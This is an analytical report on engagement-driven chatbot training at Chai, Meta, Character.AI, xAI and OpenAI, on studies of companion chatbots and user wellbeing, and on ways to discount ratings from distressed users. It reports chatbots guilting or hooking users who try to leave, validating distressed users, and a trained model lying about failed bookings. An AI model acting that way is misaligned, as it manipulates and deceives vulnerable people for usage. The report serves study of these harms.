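By Chai's own measures, a reward model trained on 12 million labelled replies made a chatbot's conversations about 51% longer, and further tuning raised the gain to as much as 70%. The team also ran a 30-day test with new users, comparing three reward models with no reward model.

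| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of new users would otherwise have been active after a month, a 30% gain would make it 13%. The 70% gain in length and the 30% gain in retention come from different tests, although the paper's summary presents the second as a result of the first. The version that raised retention by 30% made conversations only 17% longer.

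Conversation length was a poor guide to retention, since the reward model that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points, so the gap between 12% and 25% is probably real, while 25% and 30% are hard to tell apart. All three reward models cut requests for a new reply by about 8%, so a difference in the number of bad replies probably doesn't explain the gap in retention. A company that trains for longer conversations to improve retention may be making its chatbot harder to leave for little commercial benefit.

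Star ratings were less useful for lengthening conversations. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get the top rating of four stars barely changed their length, while one that predicted three stars or more increased it by about 10%. Avoiding replies that people disliked apparently mattered more than finding ones they loved.

Irvine and colleagues judged their chatbots by usage and ratings, not by how users were doing. Some of the improvement was probably harmless or even beneficial, since a model this small writes many dull or confused replies, which the reward model could filter out. A 2026 chatbot writes far fewer such replies, so selecting for engagement would have to favor other qualities, such as emotional intensity or agreeableness.

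### Meta's development cycle

Meta's team used a much stronger model and a more cautious method. *CharacterFlywheel* covers 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was to increase two engagement metrics, breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods, such as days, in which a user is active. Depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among active users.

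Like retention, neither metric can serve directly as a training reward, so the team repeated a cycle:

1. They sampled recent conversations, after filtering them for privacy and safety.
2. Trained annotators compared two replies and chose the more engaging one.
3. The team trained reward models on those choices, and separate classifiers on what users had done.
4. Several models wrote candidate replies to users' messages, and the best-scoring candidates became training examples.
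5. Reinforcement learning then raised the score from the annotator-based reward model.
6. In an A/B test, about 10% of users got the new version for a week while another 10% kept the old one.

The annotators' choices were the main reward. The classifiers for "thumbs up" and "user continues" (the user sends another message within ten minutes) only helped to rank candidates in the fourth step. This differs from Chai, because a paid annotator isn't the person in distress and doesn't need comfort. But the annotators were judging which reply was more engaging, and the A/B test then measured the whole model by usage, so a reply that kept a lonely person talking could do well at every stage.

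When the team ran reinforcement learning on messages that users had sent to the latest model, depth was 10.6% higher than with messages sent to older versions. The training optimized only the next reply, so it didn't teach the model to plan a conversation over days. Effects over a week influenced the cycle only through the A/B test.

### Seven of eight releases

The table shows the eight versions released to the public between August 2024 and March 2025, each compared with the model it was meant to replace. The last column is the share of real user messages for which the main reward model rated the new version's reply higher than the old one's. An asterisk marks changes that could easily be due to chance.

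| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model prefers new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4%* | +3.5%* | 52.2% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4%* | 53.6% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% |
| V12 | +0.1%* | −2.9% | 70.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% |
| V15 | +0.4%* | +5.0% | 55.7% |

Meta reports that seven of the eight versions raised both metrics. In its figures, seven versions raised breadth and seven raised depth, but only six raised both, and only four of those did so by clearly more than chance. Still, if the gains had all lasted and compounded, breadth would have risen by about 20% and depth by about 75% in seven months. Meta cautions that model updates don't account for all of the growth in engagement.

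Pictures also contributed to the gains, along with better conversation. V9 let users ask for pictures, and that feature alone added 1.7% to breadth, equal to the version's entire gain. V10 let characters send pictures unprompted.

V12 was an exception, and it changed the team's method. Its replies had a high preference rate from the reward model on users' messages, but people used it less. Reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards replies unlike those the reward model was trained on, so the reward model's scores were no longer reliable. Before release, V12's preference rate on internal testers' conversations was only 43.7%. The team now treats such a gap between the two rates as a warning sign and advises keeping the rate on users' messages below 65%. That limit is only a rough guide, since V11 and V14 exceeded it and were among the most successful versions.

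This safeguard would catch a chatbot that scored well on a faulty reward model but bored people. It would still approve a chatbot that scored well because it told people what they wanted to hear, if they used it more as a result.

Even a developer who noticed such a bias might not remove it by correcting the reward. In one experiment, the team deleted all emojis from replies before scoring them, so that emojis couldn't affect the score. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply during training, because it copied and amplified the style of the earlier conversation. Agreement may not spread in the same way, but if it does, a chatbot that has agreed with a user for 50 messages would be especially likely to keep agreeing.

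### What Meta checked

Meta's safety classifiers screen new characters, users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and the system blocks those judged unsafe. People review characters that are reported or whose classification is uncertain. Each new model has to pass automated tests and withstand deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The same filters remove unsafe conversations before training, so the model probably learns little from conversations about the most explicit crises.

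The team's published metrics cover engagement, general ability, formatting, language and tone. None measures distress, loneliness, dependence or well-being, although the team lists well-being among the purposes of the conversations. The team published how often the models wrongly refused a request, but not how often they gave an unsafe reply.

Some of the tone metrics could matter for vulnerable users. Between V1 and V8, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% to 63%. The team also tried to reduce preachy (overly moralising) replies, and the share of replies that weren't preachy rose from 76% in V4 to 95% in V11. This may well have helped people in distress, since few of them want a lecture. But another language model judged which replies were preachy, and it could have counted fair challenges among them. The results don't show whether the characters became less willing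 to disagree.

### Other companion companies

*CharacterFlywheel* notes that the methods of Character.AI and Replika, two of the best-known companion apps, remain opaque. Most public information about Character.AI comes from investors, journalists and courts. In a 2023 blog post quoted by Futurism, Sarah Wang, a partner at Character.AI's investor Andreessen Horowitz, praised companies that could create a "magical data feedback loop" by connecting user engagement back to the model. This sounds like the cycles at Chai and Meta, but an investor's blog post is weak evidence of how Character.AI trained its models. The company has since moved from building its own models to using open-source ones.

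Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Bloomberg's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind brought by a state. Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026) alleges that the company designed its characters to put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing and that it tracks usage by age group, including children under 13. Several passages around these claims are redacted. Character.AI has said that it "always prioritized safety for all users". Even if the company did track usage this way, that wouldn't show that it used the figures as a training reward.

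Character.AI has also deliberately reduced some of its usage. It limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then lowered the limit until it ended such chats in late November 2025 (Fortune, October 2025). The company said regulators' questions were part of the reason. Kentucky alleges that children can still get in by entering a false birth date.

Heavy use doesn't necessarily make money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that its filings describe a business that was unsustainable even without its legal costs. Each reply added to its computing costs, while subscribers paid a flat $9.99 a month. A company in that position has good reason to keep people subscribed but much less reason to prolong their conversations.

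A company can also try to increase usage through the chatbot's instructions, without any training. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, report for the Washington Post that Musk championed a metric called "user active seconds" at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Source code the newspaper obtained instructed one companion character to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", and another to add a fun question or a story if the conversation stalled. The account of the metric comes from two unnamed people, and xAI didn't respond to the newspaper's questions. Instructions like these are easy to find and delete, unlike behavior learned from millions of labels.

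### Return visits at a general assistant

OpenAI describes very different aims in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). The company wrote that its goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It said it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. But it also defended tracking return visits as a sign of usefulness, and added that people who get real help will choose to keep subscribing.

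This argument has considerable merit. Nobody has to return to ChatGPT, and most people would soon drop a tool that wasted their time. Unlike a thumbs up, a return visit also reflects what happened after the conversation. Someone who sent a disastrous email on a chatbot's advice might not come back. OpenAI has also taken steps that could shorten conversations. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* reports that the company reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, apparently meaning hints that more will follow if the user keeps chatting.

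Usage has nevertheless become more important inside the company. OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track ChatGPT's hourly, daily, weekly and monthly users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. In October 2025 he declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure, in the message that linked to the goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and has struggled to keep subscribers, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

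In August OpenAI presented return visits as evidence that ChatGPT was useful, and by October more daily use was a goal in itself. Staff who have to reach such a goal by December have a reason to favour anything that raises the number of daily users, as a more flattering model had done in April. The October goal doesn't contradict the August statement, since a company can also gain daily users by making its product faster or more accurate. The reports don't show that OpenAI trained a model on return visits.

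### What an average return rate hides

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot an average of two days a week, for a total of 2,000 days of use. A 5% increase adds 100 days. Those could come from 100 people who each find a reason to use the chatbot one more day a week, or from 20 people who used it two days a week and now use it every day because they have nobody else to talk to. The average number of users per day rises by the same amount in both cases.

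At ChatGPT's scale, the second explanation probably accounts for little. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. Even if all of them went from two days a week to seven, daily use would rise by only about 0.4%. OpenAI therefore couldn't reach a 5% target through these users alone, and doesn't need to. The greater danger is that nobody notices these users, because a change that made their lives much worse or much better would hardly affect total daily use.

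Companion apps may have a much larger share of attached users. OpenAI staff saw signs of this in 2020, when Replika ran on the company's technology. After Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. Those users had presumably been returning often, so they would have counted as satisfied customers in a retention figure. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm had been foreseen.

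Average time can be just as misleading, because it can hide how dependent some users are. Kentucky's complaint cites estimates that Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users, who spent over 2 billion minutes a month with its chatbots. That averages a little over three minutes a day per user. The same complaint repeats the allegations of Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to her lawsuit, he wrote in his journal that he could not go a single day without the character he felt he had fallen in love with.

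The choice of metric affects how much a company gains from such attachment. A count of daily users is the same whether someone sends one message or chats for eight hours, so it gives no reason to prolong a session. Meta's depth metric and xAI's active seconds reward longer use. A 19.4% rise in Meta's depth metric could mean that everyone sent about a fifth more messages. If active users averaged ten messages a week, it could also mean that one in 50 went from ten to 107 while the rest stayed the same. A company could tell these cases apart by comparing the heaviest users in the two halves of an A/B test, using data it already has.

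## What heavy use says about users' wellbeing

Even if a company knew who its heaviest users were, it would still have to find out whether the chatbot was good for them. Someone may talk to a companion chatbot every evening because it helps, or because it makes leaving awkward.

### When people try to leave

Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied how chatbots respond when users say goodbye in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They found that nearly a quarter of real users of three companion apps say goodbye before leaving. They then ran 200 simulated conversations on each of six apps. In each one, a simulated user exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye, and two people checked the chatbot's final reply for emotional manipulation.

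PolyBuzz's chatbots tried to keep the user from leaving in 59% of farewells, Talkie's in 57%, Replika's in 31%, Character.AI's in 26.5% and Chai's in 13.5%. The average for these five apps is 37.4%. A sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, produced no manipulative replies, and including it brings the share to about 31% of all 1,200 farewells. The most common tactic was to complain that the user was leaving too soon. About one in eight manipulative replies used the language of physical restraint.

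The audit doesn't show that the chatbots learned these tactics from engagement data. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. A model could also have picked up clingy farewells from romantic fiction, and users design many of the characters on Character.AI. Chai has openly described selecting replies that keep people talking, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps. Because the apps differ in many other ways, this is only weak evidence against the idea that more training on engagement leads to more manipulative goodbyes.

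The experiments give much firmer evidence about the effect of such replies. In the main one, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then said goodbye. Each received one of six replies at random and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

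| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74* |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60* |
| Complains that it's too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70* |

An asterisk marks a clear difference from the neutral farewell in intention to quit. All five manipulative replies clearly increased use. The paper's headline figure, a rise of up to 14 times, refers to messages sent after the hint. That figure is the increase, so the total was about 16 times the number sent after a neutral farewell. In absolute terms, this was only three or four messages and about 80 extra seconds. Anyone who wanted to hear the rest also had to write back at least once.

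Enjoyment doesn't explain why people stayed. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale after a 15-minute chat, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. The more forceful replies made people angry, and many wrote back to object. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied to a manipulative farewell. Three quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it, some of them reassuring the chatbot. A company that counts messages would record all these replies as extra engagement.

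Three of the five tactics raised people's intention to quit, so a company that also tracked retention might well notice that they were backfiring. But the hint, which kept people longest, did not make them more inclined to quit. If real users behave the same way, a company tracking both usage and retention would have reason to keep it. That is quite uncertain, because people were only imagining how they would feel about an app they had never used.

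In a summary of the research, De Freitas (2026) adds that people who sense manipulative intent are less easily drawn in by curiosity. This gives sceptical users some protection, but it is unclear whether it protects people in distress, or how manipulation affects people who already love their companion. Guilt explained none of the extra use in the experiments, but the participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. A plea not to leave could affect people in a romantic relationship with their companion quite differently. Harvard University's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) mentions earlier work in which De Freitas found that about half of Replika's users had such a relationship.

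### Heavy users of ChatGPT

The extra minutes in these experiments came from a deliberate trick, but most heavy use has no such obvious cause. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried to find out what is associated with it. For three months, they followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Each had been among the 1,000 most active voice users on at least one day. The researchers compared them with a random sample of people who used the same feature.

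Automated classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness or dependence. The cues were more common among heavy users, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of them. Most conversations were neutral or about a task.

The survey found much smaller differences. Of the 4,076 people who answered, 1,743 were heavy users. They were slightly more likely than the others to see ChatGPT as a friend and to be upset when its voice or personality changed, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. People chose whether to answer, and OpenAI offered the survey only on the website. Voice mode had started out on phones, so people who mostly talked to ChatGPT there could easily have missed the survey.

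A comparison like this can't show whether heavy use changed anyone. The accompanying trial looks better suited to that because it randomly assigned people to conditions. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks. They assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

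In the October 2025 revision of the paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the conditions they randomised. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they were assigned. The second finding got most of the attention, but the amount of time participants spent using ChatGPT was not randomised. That finding is therefore correlational, like the comparison of heavy and ordinary users, even though it comes from a randomised trial.

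An earlier finding from the trial has a similar problem. Phang and colleagues reported that voice was associated with better wellbeing once they controlled for usage time. But people chose how long to talk after they were assigned a voice, and the voice may have influenced that choice. Groups matched on usage may therefore differ in other ways, so the comparison loses much of the benefit of random assignment.

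The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT left people lonelier than they would otherwise have been. The link between heavy use and worse outcomes could run in either direction. A participant may have seen less of their friends because they were talking to ChatGPT. Or their partner may have moved out in the second week, leaving them lonelier and with more time to spend on ChatGPT. Adjusting for how lonely people were on the first day doesn't rule out the second possibility.

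### Following people for longer

Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can at least show which change came first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. PsyPost reports that between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially at any given time. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people whose use had increased tended to feel more isolated four months later.

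This suggests a loop, but the evidence that chatbot use predicts later loneliness is weaker than the evidence for the reverse. The link from use to loneliness appeared with a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, Folk and Dunn found that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. They call the analysis exploratory and urge caution, which seems right, since a long illness, for example, could cause both the isolation and the chatbot use.

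The same difficulty is greater in studies of companion apps, because lonely people seek these apps out. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied 1,131 users of Character.AI, 244 of whom donated their chats. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with few social ties who went to companions for emotional support had lower wellbeing. The headline suggests that companions may cause harm, but the data are correlational, and people who have few friends and are already struggling have more reason than most to look for support.

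Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* by comparing Replika users' Reddit posts with those of comparison groups. The users wrote more about their relationships, but their posts also contained more signals of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Aalto University describes the work as one of the first causal studies of its kind, but the researchers' own interviews give reason for doubt. Many of the 18 users interviewed had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship, and matching people on their past posts can't fully account for such experiences if they never posted about them.

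### Making a chatbot seek a relationship

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing which chatbot each person gets. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking: humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, confiding in the user and showing interest in them. They added or subtracted that direction in different amounts to make five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm.

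The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. The health scores are in standard deviations, and the rest are in points out of 100.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the conversations were | +7.4 |
| How helpful they were | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 |
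| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 (not significant) |

In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than the others. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had grown to like the colder versions more. People also became sadder at parting, and their sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions, even as they felt less understood. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence.

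Falling enjoyment would slowly lower user ratings, whereas growing attachment could increase return visits. Retention is meant to correct for the short-term focus of thumbs-up ratings, but a company that relies on it could mistake growing attachment, the more worrying trend, for success.

However, "dependence" is a strong word for what the researchers measured. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot they had talked to every weekday. Kirk and colleagues sorted people by their individual trends and found that 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that a relationship-seeking chatbot added one such person for every 23 exposed to it, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. Those estimates rest on short and probably noisy individual trends. Another 45% came to both like and want the chatbot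 more, as one would expect of a pleasant habit.

Moderately relationship-seeking versions had the strongest effects, while the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the setting that people found most engaging and grew most attached to. A company that kept whichever version did best in A/B tests might reach that setting without anyone intending to make users attached.

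Any average effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health over the month was tiny, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations. But this doesn't rule out serious harm to a few participants. If 2% of them had lost half a standard deviation, the average would have moved by only 0.01. Because the participants were a cross-section of the public and the researchers fixed how often they talked, the trial is good evidence about the effects of ten minutes of use a day but provides little evidence about four hours a night.

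The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People assigned to discuss emotional matters ended the month with marginally worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss British politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional group did about as well as a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the political group did a little better. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a missed benefit rather than direct harm, though people were not randomly assigned to the single-conversation group.

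In a smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. But with roughly 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

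People who wanted company more tended to see Replika as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano consider this a possible cause for concern. However, the measure of impact ignored direction, so a participant who found Replika very helpful scored the same as one who found it very harmful. The finding suggests that people who want company more are more affected, but we can't tell from it whether they are worse off.

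### Studies in which loneliness fell

Some experiments have found a clear benefit. De Freitas, who led the farewell study, is also the lead author of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026). In one of its experiments, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, while watching YouTube videos did not help. In another, which lasted a week, the companion kept reducing people's loneliness. These demanding comparisons make it hard to argue that the comfort people report is an illusion.

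A week is still short, and measures taken right after a conversation capture something different from a questionnaire about the past month. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest how both could be right. Their relationship-seeking versions lifted people's mood after each conversation by about 2.5 points more than the others, but the lift faded over the month and did not lead to better emotional or social health. A companion could ease someone's loneliness every evening and still leave them just as lonely in general. That temporary relief may still be worthwhile for someone with no one to call.

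AI companions can also help one part of a person's life while harming another. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which companions improved users' own mental health but may have hurt their relationships with other people. We also can't infer from an average benefit how the people most at risk will fare. De Freitas told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that chatbots for the loneliest groups, such as older people and young men, would need careful instructions and perhaps regulation.

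### Reading one person's usage

Suppose the user who wanted to resign comes back every night for two weeks. They may be planning a sensible way out of the job, or going over the same humiliation with a chatbot that always agrees. A sudden stop is just as ambiguous, since they may have recovered or be in hospital.

Heavy users are, on average, lonelier and show more signs of dependence, whether heavy use is the cause or the result. So a sudden rise in someone's use might be a reason to look more closely, but usage would be a crude signal of vulnerability. If 20 of 1,000 users were vulnerable, and the 100 heaviest users were three times as likely to be vulnerable as the rest, the heaviest 100 would include 5 vulnerable users and 95 who were not. The other 15 vulnerable users would be among the 900 whose use looks ordinary.

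Even for those five, the figures wouldn't show whether the chatbot was part of the problem or the main thing helping them cope. To find out, a company would have to read the conversations or ask the person how they were doing. A reward for longer or more frequent use goes up with use whether the chatbot is helping or harming the person.

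## Discounting or filtering ratings given in distress

A company that collects user feedback can still decide which clicks to trust. It could treat the thumbs up from the shaking user who wants to resign as weaker evidence than one for help with a spreadsheet. It has at least five ways to do so:

1. Drop all ratings from conversations that show distress.
2. Keep these ratings but give them less weight.
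3. Discount only the thumbs up and keep the thumbs down.
4. Ask another model to judge the reply, and discard or reverse a thumbs up for a harmful one.
5. Weight each user's ratings by how reliable that user seems.

Discounting and filtering adapt standard remedies for bad data. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lists re-weighting and selecting examples among the existing ways to train on preference labels that favor the wrong response. But nobody appears to have published a test of either remedy on ratings from distressed users, and no company appears to have reported using one for this purpose. Sharma and colleagues, who found high approval for disempowering conversations, suggest learning from long-term outcomes instead.

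Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, came close to the third design, although they studied written comments such as "Great job!" rather than clicks. In two public collections of chats, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In the examples the researchers read, users tended to praise a chatbot for not refusing an inappropriate request, so the researchers used only the complaints to improve replies. Praise wasn't always a bad sign, though, since in one of the collections the requests that led to it were also the best written.

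The last two designs have had more direct tests, with simulated users, trolls and paid annotators, but not with people in distress.

### What a smaller weight does

The effect of a weight depends on the KL penalty, which limits how far training can move the model. If training continues until reward and penalty balance, the chance of each reply is proportional to its starting chance times exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Dividing the chance of a validating reply by the chance of any other reply gives the odds of validating:

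new odds = starting odds × exp(w·d/β)

Here d is how much higher the approval score is for a validating reply, and w is the weight on that score in distressed conversations. Suppose the model initially validates users in 10% of these conversations, d is 1 and β is 0.5.

| Weight on approval (w) | Starting odds multiplied by | Share of replies that validate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 23% |
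| 0.25 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 0 | 1 | 10% |

Cutting the weight on ratings given in distress to a quarter removes more than four fifths of the increase, so a company could limit the damage without ignoring those ratings completely. But the result depends just as much on the penalty β. If the company also cut β to a quarter, the model would validate 45% of the time again.

To get the effect in the table, a company has to reduce the approval score itself when it trains the chatbot on distressed conversations. If it instead gives distressed users' ratings a quarter of the usual weight when it trains the reward model, d may hardly shrink, because a reward model that can recognise distress would learn almost the same preference as before. For example, if 100 such ratings of validating replies include 80 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, the discount reduces them to the equivalent of 20 and 5, which is still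 80% approval. The discount would matter only where the reward model had too little data to treat distressed conversations separately.

Discounting only the thumbs up from distressed users removes just part of the bias toward validation, because these users can also give candid replies a thumbs down. Suppose 80% of their ratings for validating replies are thumbs up, compared with 60% for candid ones, and the company counts a thumbs up as +1 and a thumbs down as −1. Validating replies then average 0.6 and candid ones 0.2. If the company instead counts each thumbs up as 0, the averages become −0.2 and −0.4, so validating replies still score higher.

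| Treatment of ratings from distressed users | Average for validating replies | Average for candid replies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Thumbs up at a quarter | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Thumbs up ignored | −0.20 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Both at a quarter | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Even if the company ignores every thumbs up, half the gap remains. Discounting both thumbs up and thumbs down works better, but it also reduces the influence of justified complaints.

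### Habits learned from other users

Setting the weight to zero keeps validation at 10% only if nothing else in training makes the model more validating. The same model answers everyone, so what it learns from calm users' ratings can carry over to its answers to distressed users. Suppose those ratings raise validation in ordinary conversations from 10% to 30%, and half of that shift, measured in log-odds, carries over. Even with every rating given in distress discarded, the model would then validate distressed users about 18% of the time, more than the 15% in the table for a weight of a quarter.

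There is decent evidence that such habits spread. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, models applied their harmful behaviour to kinds of problem they hadn't trained on, and sometimes to entirely different settings. A model that had learned to play down the dangers of risky actions also consistently lied about failed bookings. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warm without using ratings, and the models' errors increased most when users expressed sadness. Ratings from users who are well but prefer warmth could therefore affect how models respond to users in distress.

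If a company drops all ratings from distressed conversations, a reward model trained on the rest will still score replies in those conversations, based on what calm users like. To avoid this, the company would have to turn off the approval score there and rely on other rewards. In a system like Meta's, where each reward model has its own set of prompts, this could mean moving distressed conversations from the approval set to one that rewards helpfulness or safety.

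What a model learns from one group of users doesn't necessarily carry over to another, since it can learn to treat a recognisable group differently, as it did with the 2% of gameable users. A company could use that ability to protect people by rewarding careful replies whenever a conversation shows distress. Discounting ratings doesn't do this on its own, because it removes the reward for validation without adding one for careful replies.

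### Finding the distressed conversations

All of the designs that single out distress depend on a classifier to find it. Sharma and colleagues found severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations, which can serve as a rough stand-in for acute distress. Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of distressed conversations, and 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly passes 99% of the others. In 300,000 conversations, it would produce these results:

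| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| In distress | 900 | 100 |
| Not in distress | 2,990 | 296,010 |

Only 900 of the 3,890 flags, or about 23%, are correct. That would be a serious problem if each flag led to a call to emergency services, but it matters much less for discounting ratings, because the company loses only about 1% of its data to false alarms.

The 100 missed conversations are a bigger concern because their ratings keep their full weight. If the misses were random, the average weight on approval in distressed conversations would be 0.1, and the model in the earlier example would validate about 12% of the time. But misses are rarely random, and a classifier may regularly overlook people who describe a crisis in a flat or joking tone. If the chatbot can recognise that tone, it can learn from these people's undiscounted ratings and validate them 45% of the time. The discount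 would then protect only people who express distress in ways the classifier detects.

Language models make systematic mistakes of this kind. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) examines how models explain their ratings of posts about well-being. The models often gave more weight to a few loaded words, such as "existential crisis", than to whether the person was coping. They tended to rate distress as absent if the writer described it in the past tense or the story ended well. One model confidently rated distress as absent in a post that contained self-harm language, because it treated the post as a routine question about benefits.

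Searching for explicit signs of danger would miss even more. Sharma and colleagues found no explicit self-harm content in most conversations with moderate or severe vulnerability. Isolation, conflict and relationship crises were the most common problems, and people can discuss those without using words a crisis filter would catch.

A broader definition of distress would make the flags more accurate if the classifier performed equally well. By November 2025, about 4% of rated conversations showed moderate vulnerability. At that rate, the same classifier, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, would be right in about 79% of its flags. However, milder distress is harder to recognise, so that sensitivity and specificity are probably too optimistic. The classifier would also miss vulnerable users who show no distress.

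Even an excellent classifier for distress would do little to change which model a company launches. If one rating in 300 comes from someone in distress, dropping those ratings hardly changes the average in an A/B test. For distressed conversations to affect the decision, the company would have to report them separately and be prepared to stop a release over a bad result.

### Letting a judge overrule the user

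A company can avoid some of these difficulties by judging the reply instead of the user's state. It can keep a distressed user's thumbs up on a kind and sensible answer but use another model to override a thumbs up on a reply that encourages a relapse. Williams and colleagues tried this because they expected the harm in their simulations to be obvious to any outside observer.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested four versions. In the first, the judge received a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour, and the researchers discarded any conversation it flagged. In the second, it received a longer set of written principles. In the third, it rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded any conversation rated above 2. The fourth used the general instruction again but kept the rejected replies as negative examples, so a reply that had received a thumbs up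 counted as a thumbs down.

The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but less than the researchers had expected, and none of the four versions was clearly best. The stricter scale and the negative examples each had some advantages, but these weren't additive when the researchers combined the two.

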